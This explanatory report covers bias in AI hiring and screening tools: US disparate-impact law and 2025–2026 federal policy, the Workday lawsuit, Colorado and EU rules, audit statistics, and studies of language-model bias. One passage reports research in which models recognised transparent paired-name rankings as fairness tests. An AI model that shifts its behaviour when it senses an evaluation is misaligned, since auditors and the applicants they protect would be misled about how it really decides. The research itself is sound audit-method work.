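Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The company required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test, which excluded Black workers disproportionately, although neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote this kind of liability into the statute in 1991. As the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes it, a claim now has three steps:

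1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

An employer whose model selects one group half as often as another therefore has a good reason to narrow the gap. But Title VII also forbids treating an individual worse because of race or sex, which limits how the employer can do it.

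The 1991 amendments explicitly forbid employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This banned a practice that many public employment offices had used in the 1980s. They ranked job seekers by percentile within their own racial group, so two people with the same raw score could receive different results.

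Hardt and colleagues' method of setting a separate cut-off for each group fits that description almost exactly. An employer might argue that a score computed from a résumé is not a "test", but would still face the general rule against disparate treatment. The ban does not mention age or disability, and it does not apply to lenders or hospitals, which other laws govern.

Under Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), discarding a result can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters it would consider for promotion. White candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because a decision based on race required a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made the city liable, and a gap in pass rates was not enough. An employer is in a similar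 position if it ranks real applicants with a model and then scraps the ranking because the impact ratio is 0.5.

The Court distinguished this from planning a test. Title VII does not prevent an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It is therefore much safer to measure and correct a model before using it on applicants than afterwards.

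### Choosing among models of similar accuracy

The third step of a disparate-impact claim concerns what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Developers can often find one because many different models predict about equally well. A search might go as follows:

1. Train many models without group membership, varying the features and settings.
2. Measure each model's accuracy and impact ratio on held-out people whose group is known.
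3. Discard the models that predict noticeably worse than the best one.
4. Choose the remaining model with the highest impact ratio, and measure it again on new people.

Suppose the search produces these candidates:

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 82.0% | 0.70 |
| Model 2 | 81.9% | 0.83 |
| Model 3 | 79.0% | 0.95 |

The employer can use Model 2 without knowing any new applicant's group. If the test covered 5,000 people and Models 1 and 2 disagreed about 200 of them, their accuracy would have to differ by about 0.55 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A difference of 0.1 points is therefore almost no reason to prefer Model 1. Model 3 loses three points of accuracy, so an employer could reasonably deny that it is equally effective.

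The final check matters because the model with the best measured result is often one whose measurement error happened to be favourable. Suppose 50 models all have a true impact ratio of 0.75, and each measurement has an independent error of typically 0.05. The highest measured ratio would then be about 0.86. The exaggeration is usually smaller when developers test all the models on the same people, because the measurement errors are similar.

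Applicants will find it hard to use this argument in court. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that they must prove the alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account, and should lose if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. To show that Model 2 existed, an applicant would usually need the employer's data and the means to train models on it. The search is therefore more practical for an employer that wants to do it than for an applicant who sues.

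### Is constrained training disparate treatment?

The argument for allowing a fairness constraint is that a finished model that does not receive race as an input applies the same formula to everyone, so two applicants with identical features have the same chance. Race influenced only the model's design, before anyone had taken the test or earned a place. On this reading, constrained training is the kind of planning that Ricci permits.

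The legal case against a fairness constraint starts with the developer's purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a race-neutral action is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group that loses places. A fairness constraint puts that purpose in numerical form. To meet the constraint, the reductions method can penalize a model more for rejecting a qualified person from one group than from the other. A rejected applicant from the other group could call that weighting a racial preference. The Office also holds that disparate-impact law protects majority and minority groups equally, so such an applicant would not face a higher burden for belonging to the majority.

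Taken literally, the Office's argument would also make it illegal for an employer to choose Model 2 because of its higher impact ratio. But Title VII can make an employer liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, and the Office accepts that step of the test. Adopting such an alternative must therefore be lawful at least sometimes. The objection is stronger when a constraint reduces accuracy to reach a numerical target than when it is used to choose between nearly equal models or to correct a demonstrated error in the labels.

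Searching for a model would also be hard to distinguish from constraining one. Agarwal and colleagues' grid search is itself a search over many models, and an ordinary search without constraints could arrive at the same model. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the method used to find a model affects its legality.

A method's legal risk can depend more on its details than on its name. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained model, for example, still took group membership as an input. An employer using such a model would need to know each applicant's group and would score otherwise identical people from different groups differently. That is much harder to defend than a constraint on a model that never receives group membership.

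A correction that keeps group membership out of the decision can also hurt the people it is meant to help, as in the earlier example of applicants with diplomas. So the legally safer version of a constraint may be the one that levels down.

Employers once had more official support for race-conscious correction. EEOC regulations encourage employers to analyse their own practices and to take "reasonable action" if they find an actual or potential adverse impact. That action may include goals and timetables that take race or sex into account. The Supreme Court also allowed some voluntary affirmative-action plans in 1979 and 1987. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the regulations unlawful and suggests that later rulings may have undermined the older cases. An employer who follows a bias audit with an openly race-conscious correction now takes a greater legal risk.

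### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and requires all agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability. The order gave the Attorney General and the head of the EEOC 45 days to reassess pending cases under civil rights law, and agencies that enforce fair-lending and housing law had the same deadline. It also called for a review of existing court orders and settlements. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, describes this review as pressure on agencies to ask courts to lift remedies the agencies have already won.

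The order calls disparate impact a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination". That is hard to reconcile with the three-step test, in which the applicant must identify the practice that caused the gap and the employer can justify that practice. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the test.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 tries to narrow the test by reinterpreting it. It argues that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a means of exposing likely intentional discrimination, and it proposes three limits:

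- **Justification.** A practice only has to be a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job.
- **Causation.** Applicants have to show that the practice itself caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- **Alternatives.** Applicants have to identify an available alternative that works equally well and has less impact.

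The limit on justification would help vendors most. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact must validate it, for instance by showing that scores correlate with important parts of the job. The Office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study, and calls the requirement unlawful. On its reading, a résumé model with a plausible connection to the job could satisfy the second step without a validation study. That would weaken an important check on biased labels, because these studies test whether the scores predict real performance.

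Lawyers disagree about who has to follow the opinion. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, but Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. The difference is small for most private employers, because the EEOC enforces Title VII against them. On 30 June 2026, the agency rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

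Courts do not have to adopt the Office's interpretation, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The Office also left age discrimination aside, because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race. An employer who stops testing because federal enforcement has weakened could still lose a private lawsuit.

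Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 make an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 covers employers' use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if the employer didn't intend it. Executive Order 14281 directs the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules or they violate the Constitution, so these protections may face challenges too.

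### Can applicants sue the software company?

Many employers buy their screening software, so the vendor that could correct a model and the employer that rejects the applicant are often different companies. The court in Mobley v. Workday, filed in 2023, may decide whether applicants can hold the vendor responsible. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on Black applicants, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

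The court dismissed Mobley's original complaint but allowed him to amend it, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting him, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Mobley argues that Workday is liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, not as his prospective employer. In July 2024 the court let claims on that theory proceed, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

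On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective lawsuit. It found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar is low at this stage. The court did not decide whether the software discriminates. In June 2026 it ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

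More than 15,000 people have joined the age case. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make the decisions and choose whether to switch on the three disputed features, which two companies built and trained on different data. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined.

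The dispute shows how much a claim depends on records. The data that Workday handed over does not include applicants' ages, so nobody can use it to compute the selection rates of older and younger applicants. The plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and also gave no opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes in their declarations, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected, whatever software the employer used. A useful comparison would cover all applicants and show whether the gap between age groups was larger at employers that used a disputed feature.

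The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If the agency theory succeeds at trial, vendors will have a direct reason to test their models. If it fails, applicants may have to sue employers one by one, and many of those employers cannot inspect or retrain the software they use.

### What Colorado repealed and what it kept

Colorado was going to require much more of both vendors and employers. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of its act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes a duty to use reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that used a high-risk system would be presumed to have met this duty if it took certain steps, including an impact assessment and a yearly review of whether the system was discriminating.

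The act never took full effect. Its main duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, but the state postponed them to 30 June. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

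| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Assessment by the user | Impact assessment and annual review | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the state | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
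| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and education. Developers must tell their customers a tool's purpose, the categories of data they trained it on and its known limitations. Employers must notify applicants that they use such a tool. A human reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and may not simply accept the tool's output.

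These rights help with errors in one person's file, such as a job missing from a work history, but are much less useful against a gap between groups. A woman who receives an explanation does not learn how often the tool rejects other women, and the right to correct data does not cover predictions or scores. Nobody has to calculate selection rates, although New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

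The liability provisions may have more effect. Under Colorado's existing discrimination law, a court can hold both the developer and the user of a tool liable and must divide fault by their share in the violation. The developer is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Complying with the notice rules is no defence to a discrimination claim. Contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination are void, except where a developer's customer misuses the tool. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

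The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 directly regulates the data behind high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 10, providers must use training and testing data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for its purpose. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data.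 These duties cover both under-representation and label bias, but Article 10 sets no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule and does not specify which fairness criterion to use.

EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing special categories of data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A provider cannot check for ethnic bias without some information about ethnicity, so the AI Act includes a narrow exception to the prohibition, which the 2026 amendments moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

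Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of personal data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* adds the condition that other data, including synthetic data, would not do the job effectively. In the original act, the other conditions included strict access controls, a ban on passing the data to others, and deletion once the provider had corrected the bias. A provider could meet such conditions by recording ethnicity for a test sample and deleting it afterwards. Separate cut-offs for each ethnic group would be hard to reconcile with them, because the provider's customers would need to know every applicant's ethnicity for as long as they used the system.

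The European Commission had proposed a broader permission to process data for bias detection, covering providers and users of all AI systems and models. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing such processing only when strictly necessary and within clear limits, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the strict standard for high-risk systems, while Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes an extended legal basis for some bias-detection processing.

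The same amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those on data, from 2 August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and from 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, so providers can already use the permission to look for bias, more than a year before the duty to do so begins.

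A correction can breach EU equality law even when the provider is allowed to process the data. That law restricts both direct discrimination and neutral practices that disadvantage a group. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule because employers still had to consider each candidate individually. A correction that gives one group an automatic bonus would be difficult to defend under those rulings.

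## What can an audit find, and what must the auditor see?

A bias audit can be internal, commissioned or independent. In an internal audit, a company's own staff test the system, and the company decides what they test and whether to publish the results. In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outside firm, which sees what the contract allows and may hope for repeat business. Independent auditors, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, have less reason to please the company but usually get less access. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) note in *Access Denied* that the audited organisation mostly sets the terms on which outsiders get data. They also describe how corporate pressure ended the group AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Instagram.

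### What each kind of access reveals

| What the auditor sees | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Whether a name or other signal of group changes a decision | Gaps among real applicants, wrong labels |
| Records of real decisions | Unequal selection rates, and the stage where they arise | The cause of a gap, and unequal error rates if nobody recorded who was qualified |
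| The model's internals | Whether the model represents group membership and uses it | What people do with the output |
| Training data and documentation | Under-representation, a badly chosen label | How the finished model behaves |

Auditors with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while those with white-box access can also inspect and retrain the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, data, documentation and the results of internal tests. The paper argues that black-box auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test can fix the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

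*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives direct evidence about the system in use. An auditor can also submit the same application to a model thousands of times, which would not be possible with a human recruiter. Some faults can't be found with black-box access alone. For example, Obermeyer's team compared the patient-selection program's scores with health records to find that it used spending in place of need.

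Poor records can mislead an auditor too. Zaccour and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending in Georgia and public health insurance in New York, then simulated audits with damaged data. When the true gap in selection rates was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of their estimates from 1,000 people, and 25% of those from 500, identified the wrong group as disadvantaged. Their repeated resampling widened the spread of the estimates, so a single sample would probably mislead less often.

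They also tested synthetic records, which describe invented people who statistically resemble the real ones. Records from all four generators understated the gap wherever there was one, and those from one generator always indicated parity. This matters in the EU, where providers may use data on ethnicity to look for bias only if alternatives such as synthetic data would not work. Simple counts of right and wrong decisions in each group did much better. Even with random noise added to protect privacy, they were unlikely to mislead an auditor if they covered more than 5,000 people. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts when it investigated the tax authority's fraud detection for childcare allowances. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

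### Changing only the name

A paired test needs only black-box access. For a hiring model, it goes as follows:

1. Take a résumé and remove the name and other signs of the applicant's group.
2. Make two copies, and give one a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name.
3. Submit each copy separately, with the same job and the same instructions.
4. Repeat with many résumés, names and jobs.
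5. Count the pairs in which only one copy succeeded, and check whether one group wins more of them than chance would explain.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both copies in all but 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. Only the White-named candidate passed in b = 953 of those, and only the Black-named one in c = 443, which accounts for its gap of 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the pairs with matching answers and computes

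(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a credible explanation.

The test shows that the name changed some decisions, but it doesn't show what the model inferred from the name. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked how models perceived its test names and found that perceived social class varied with perceived race.

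A name swap also misses signals elsewhere in a résumé. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural markers. Eighteen models ranked the eight demographic groups in a broadly similar order.

### Comparing real outcomes

An outcome study uses records of actual cases:

1. Obtain the group and the decision for everyone who applied, at each stage if possible.
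2. Calculate each group's selection rate and the impact ratio.
3. If the records show who was really qualified, calculate error rates as well.
4. Test whether chance could explain the gaps.
5. Repeat the comparison within types of job or levels of experience, to see where a gap arises.

The usual test for two selection rates p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

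where p is the selection rate of both groups together. If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Suppose the rates are 50% and 40% in two groups of equal size n. Then p is 0.45, and z = 0.10/√(0.495/n). z reaches 1.96 when n is about 191. With 30 people per group, the gap must be about 25 points to reach that threshold. If 15 of 30 people succeed in one group, the test detects a difference only if 7 or fewer succeed in the other.

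Even 191 people per group is too few for a dependable audit. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the measured gap will be below 10 points about half the time, and the test will then fail to detect the real gap. Raising the chance of detecting it, called the test's power, from 50% to 80% takes about 388 people per group.

An auditor who finds "no significant difference" in a small group has learned little. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect at each group size, so that readers can distinguish a fair result from an uninformative one. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 240,000 records per group and selection rates near 10%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, although it may hardly matter.

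### Why a system can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose a model ignores names, rejects anyone who has taken a career break, and selects everyone else. If 20% of men and 50% of women have taken a break, the model selects 80% of men and 50% of women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.63. Yet changing the name on a résumé never changes the decision.

Another model deducts 5 points from any application with a woman's name and accepts scores of 60 or more. If the women who apply score 5 points higher than the men before the deduction, the selection rates are equal. A paired test exposes the deduction, because a résumé worth 62 points passes with a man's name and fails with a woman's. In US law, the deduction looks like disparate treatment, while the career-break rule raises a question of disparate impact.

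Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to separate these routes. They used US population statistics to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that education, experience, names and addresses varied with race and gender roughly as they do in real life. They then divided each model's total gap into an effect through qualifications, an effect through names and addresses, and a remaining direct effect.

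In 6 of the 120 comparisons, the direct and indirect parts cancelled out, so an outcome study would have detected no gap. In another 6, the gap came only from differences in qualifications.

A direct effect also appeared in 49 of the 80 comparisons in which the résumé neither stated nor pictured the person's group. The models could only have inferred the group from something else in the résumé, so some of the direct effect may come from names or other clues that the statistical analysis captured too coarsely. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size.

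### False alarms from many groups

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the system is fair and the tests are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues' audit of 14 models found ten significant racial gaps, and eight remained after this correction. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. With 20 tests, z must reach about 3.02, so a gap between 50% and 40% needs about 450 people per group to be significant, up from 191.

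Comparing the highest group with the lowest causes a related error. Morla and colleagues measured the range of scores across six groups and compared it with the difference between two runs of the same model on the same input. In an early draft, they found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it as a sign of substantial disparity. They later proved that six groups would give an average ratio of about 2.25 even with no disparity, because the range of six random numbers is usually wider than the difference between two.

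The impact ratio has the same weakness, because it divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose a fair system gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and the applicants fall into six groups of 30. By chance, the highest group rate will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%. Their ratio is about 0.62, so a system with no bias would usually fail the four-fifths rule.

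### An audit of a public employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with the help of TalentClue, a commercial search platform. In an audit published in August 2026, Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages:

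1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters, without keeping a record of them.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, which keeps its matching and ranking rules secret.
5. TalentClue returns some profiles, and nobody records whom it left out.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist without recording the reasons.
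7. The employer interviews candidates and decides, and the agency does not systematically collect the results.

The agency cooperated and supplied its records, but neither it nor the auditor could see TalentClue's rules or any fairness tests the vendor had run. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody knows how often they did so.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not significant, and the figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. Shortlisting rates within particular groups of jobs and candidates were less equal:

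| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

The ratios for mid-salary jobs, full-time jobs and older candidates were all below 0.8. The process also matched women to lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the records.

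A test of TalentClue alone would have missed disparities from the analysts' keywords and shortlists, from employers' requirements, or from who registered. Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much each of these contributed. The audit also did not test the platform separately, so TalentClue might have failed such a test. The reassuring result, the overall comparison of hires, relies on the stage with the poorest records. A simple comparison of shortlisting rates would have suggested a problem in 2017, when the gap between men and women was 6.5 points. By 2022 the gap was 1.3 points, although shortlisting rates had roughly halved for everyone, so an audit of a single year would have been a poor guide to the others.

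The records also limit how firmly anyone can interpret the gaps. They contain no skills or work experience, so the auditor could not compare equally qualified people. Gender was missing from 24% of them. One candidate can appear in many records, which makes the results of the significance tests look more certain than they are. Galdón-Clavell raises the possibility that older people are absent because of how the data was prepared. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates less than a third as often as men, but this finding rests on 285 records. It forwarded no non-binary candidates to an employer, but at the rate for Spanish candidates it would have forwarded only one or two.

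### Auditing one decision at a time

A gap between groups does not tell a rejected applicant whether the model treated her differently. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposed a method in August 2026 that checks each decision separately:

1. Sort the features into merits, such as education, and protected characteristics with their close proxies.
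2. Record the applicant's normal score.
3. Change the protected characteristics and proxies to those of the favoured group, keep the merits the same, and score the applicant again.
4. Flag the decision if the outcome changes.
5. Fit a simple linear model to the scores to estimate how much each characteristic contributed.

Barach tested this on a model that predicts high income from census data and had an impact ratio of 0.08 for women. Changing the characteristics altered 8.0% of decisions and turned a rejection into an acceptance in 0.9% of all cases. Reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores moved most would find 55% of these harmed applicants, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. But that comparison understates the method's value and is a poor test of it, because the two scores already identify every harmed applicant by definition, so a reviewer could go straight to the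 0.9%.

The method can find only the influence of proxies the auditor lists. Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women to only 0.45, partly because education and working hours, which Barach counted as merits, also differ between men and women. The explanations are also approximate. In Barach's worked example, a rejected applicant's score was 38.1 points lower than it would have been for the favoured group, but the three listed factors account for only 21.5 of those points.

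Barach also trained the audited models and gave them race or sex as an input. A commercial screening model may instead infer race or sex from dozens of weaker clues, which would be much harder to list. Barach presents a flag as a reason for human review, not proof of discrimination.

### Language models in hiring

Paired tests of language models give conflicting results. In Karvonen and Marks's 2025 tests, gaps appeared or vanished depending on the details in the prompt. Several studies from 2026 help explain why.

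One reason is that researchers change different things. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

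However, besides changing names, titles and pronouns, the researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They then tested the two influences separately on 300 of the résumés, using four models. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, whatever the candidate's gender, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Much of the original gap therefore came from the adjectives, and a woman who calls herself decisive might avoid that part.

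The job advertisement can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it stressed cultural fit. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 80 versions of each résumé with Indian names and found no overall difference in scores, but saw signs of a difference for particular combinations of model and job. An auditor therefore has to test the model with the employer's actual advertisements and instructions.

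Group averages can also hide unstable decisions. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), models that scored résumés directly consistently favoured some racial groups. When they were given only one evaluative sentence from an AI-written summary, no group had a consistent advantage, but the same résumé still received different scores under different names. An auditor who compares only group averages would miss this variation, even though it could lose a candidate an interview.

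Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked whether the form of the question explains the disagreement. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any racial difference in rank they measured.

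Vohra and Ravikiran added biases of known size to the rankings to check that they could have detected a bias. They reliably detected the large ones but could not distinguish the smallest from zero. Their results make large gaps unlikely for these models and short prompts, but do not rule out small ones.

They also examined whether models detect that they are being tested. When asked to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them equally every time, and later described the request as a fairness test in about 89% of cases. An auditor therefore cannot learn from such a transparent test how a model ranks realistic applicants. The equal ranks do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied copies that differed only in a hobby. Mixing candidates of different quality disguised the test's purpose, and the models then mentioned a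 fairness test only 2% of the time.

### Everyday tasks

Most audits cover areas that regulators already watch, such as hiring. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) covers ordinary activities. GPT-5.4 played fictional people of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters per group, and chose between two reasonable actions in each situation. The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic, and collected 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. For example, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the other characters did.

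The researchers then showed 306 of the cases to 500 American adults, who chose which of two cases needed review more urgently. Participants prioritized higher-stakes decisions and cases in which a whole group acted alike. The type of activity explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, so a regulator who audits by sector could overlook cases that people care about.

However, individual judgements were unreliable. Different people who saw the same two cases agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some also accepted stereotypes that seemed realistic to them. One objected that the model made women seem afraid of a stranger at the door, while another thought the same behaviour fitted women.

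The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for it. If a situation produced no significant difference, they could replace it up to three times, and they did not correct for the repeated attempts. With four attempts at the 5% level, chance could produce up to about 150 cases from 804 combinations. Most findings are probably not due to chance, since two other models ranked the groups similarly in more than 90% of the cases retested. But those models received the same situations and characters, which GPT-5.4 had written, so stereotypes in that material could have shaped all three sets of results. The test also measures how a model portrays people from a group, which may differ from how it treats a real user.

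## When do audits lead to fairer systems?

The people who find a gap between groups rarely control the system that produced it, so the system's owner has to choose to fix the gap or be made to. Several companies chose to fix theirs after Gender Shades, an audit of face analysis software. New York City later tried to put similar pressure on employers by law, with much weaker results.

### A public test of face analysis

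In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and recorded each person's gender and skin tone. The programs were less accurate for women and for people with darker skin. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, notes that the disparities grew when the auditors considered gender and skin tone together.

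The auditors published the companies' names, and all three released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs and added programs from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each program got the gender wrong.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, re-audit | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, re-audit |
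|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

The three named companies cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The gaps between groups narrowed because error fell most for darker-skinned women, and it did not rise for lighter-skinned men. IBM still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

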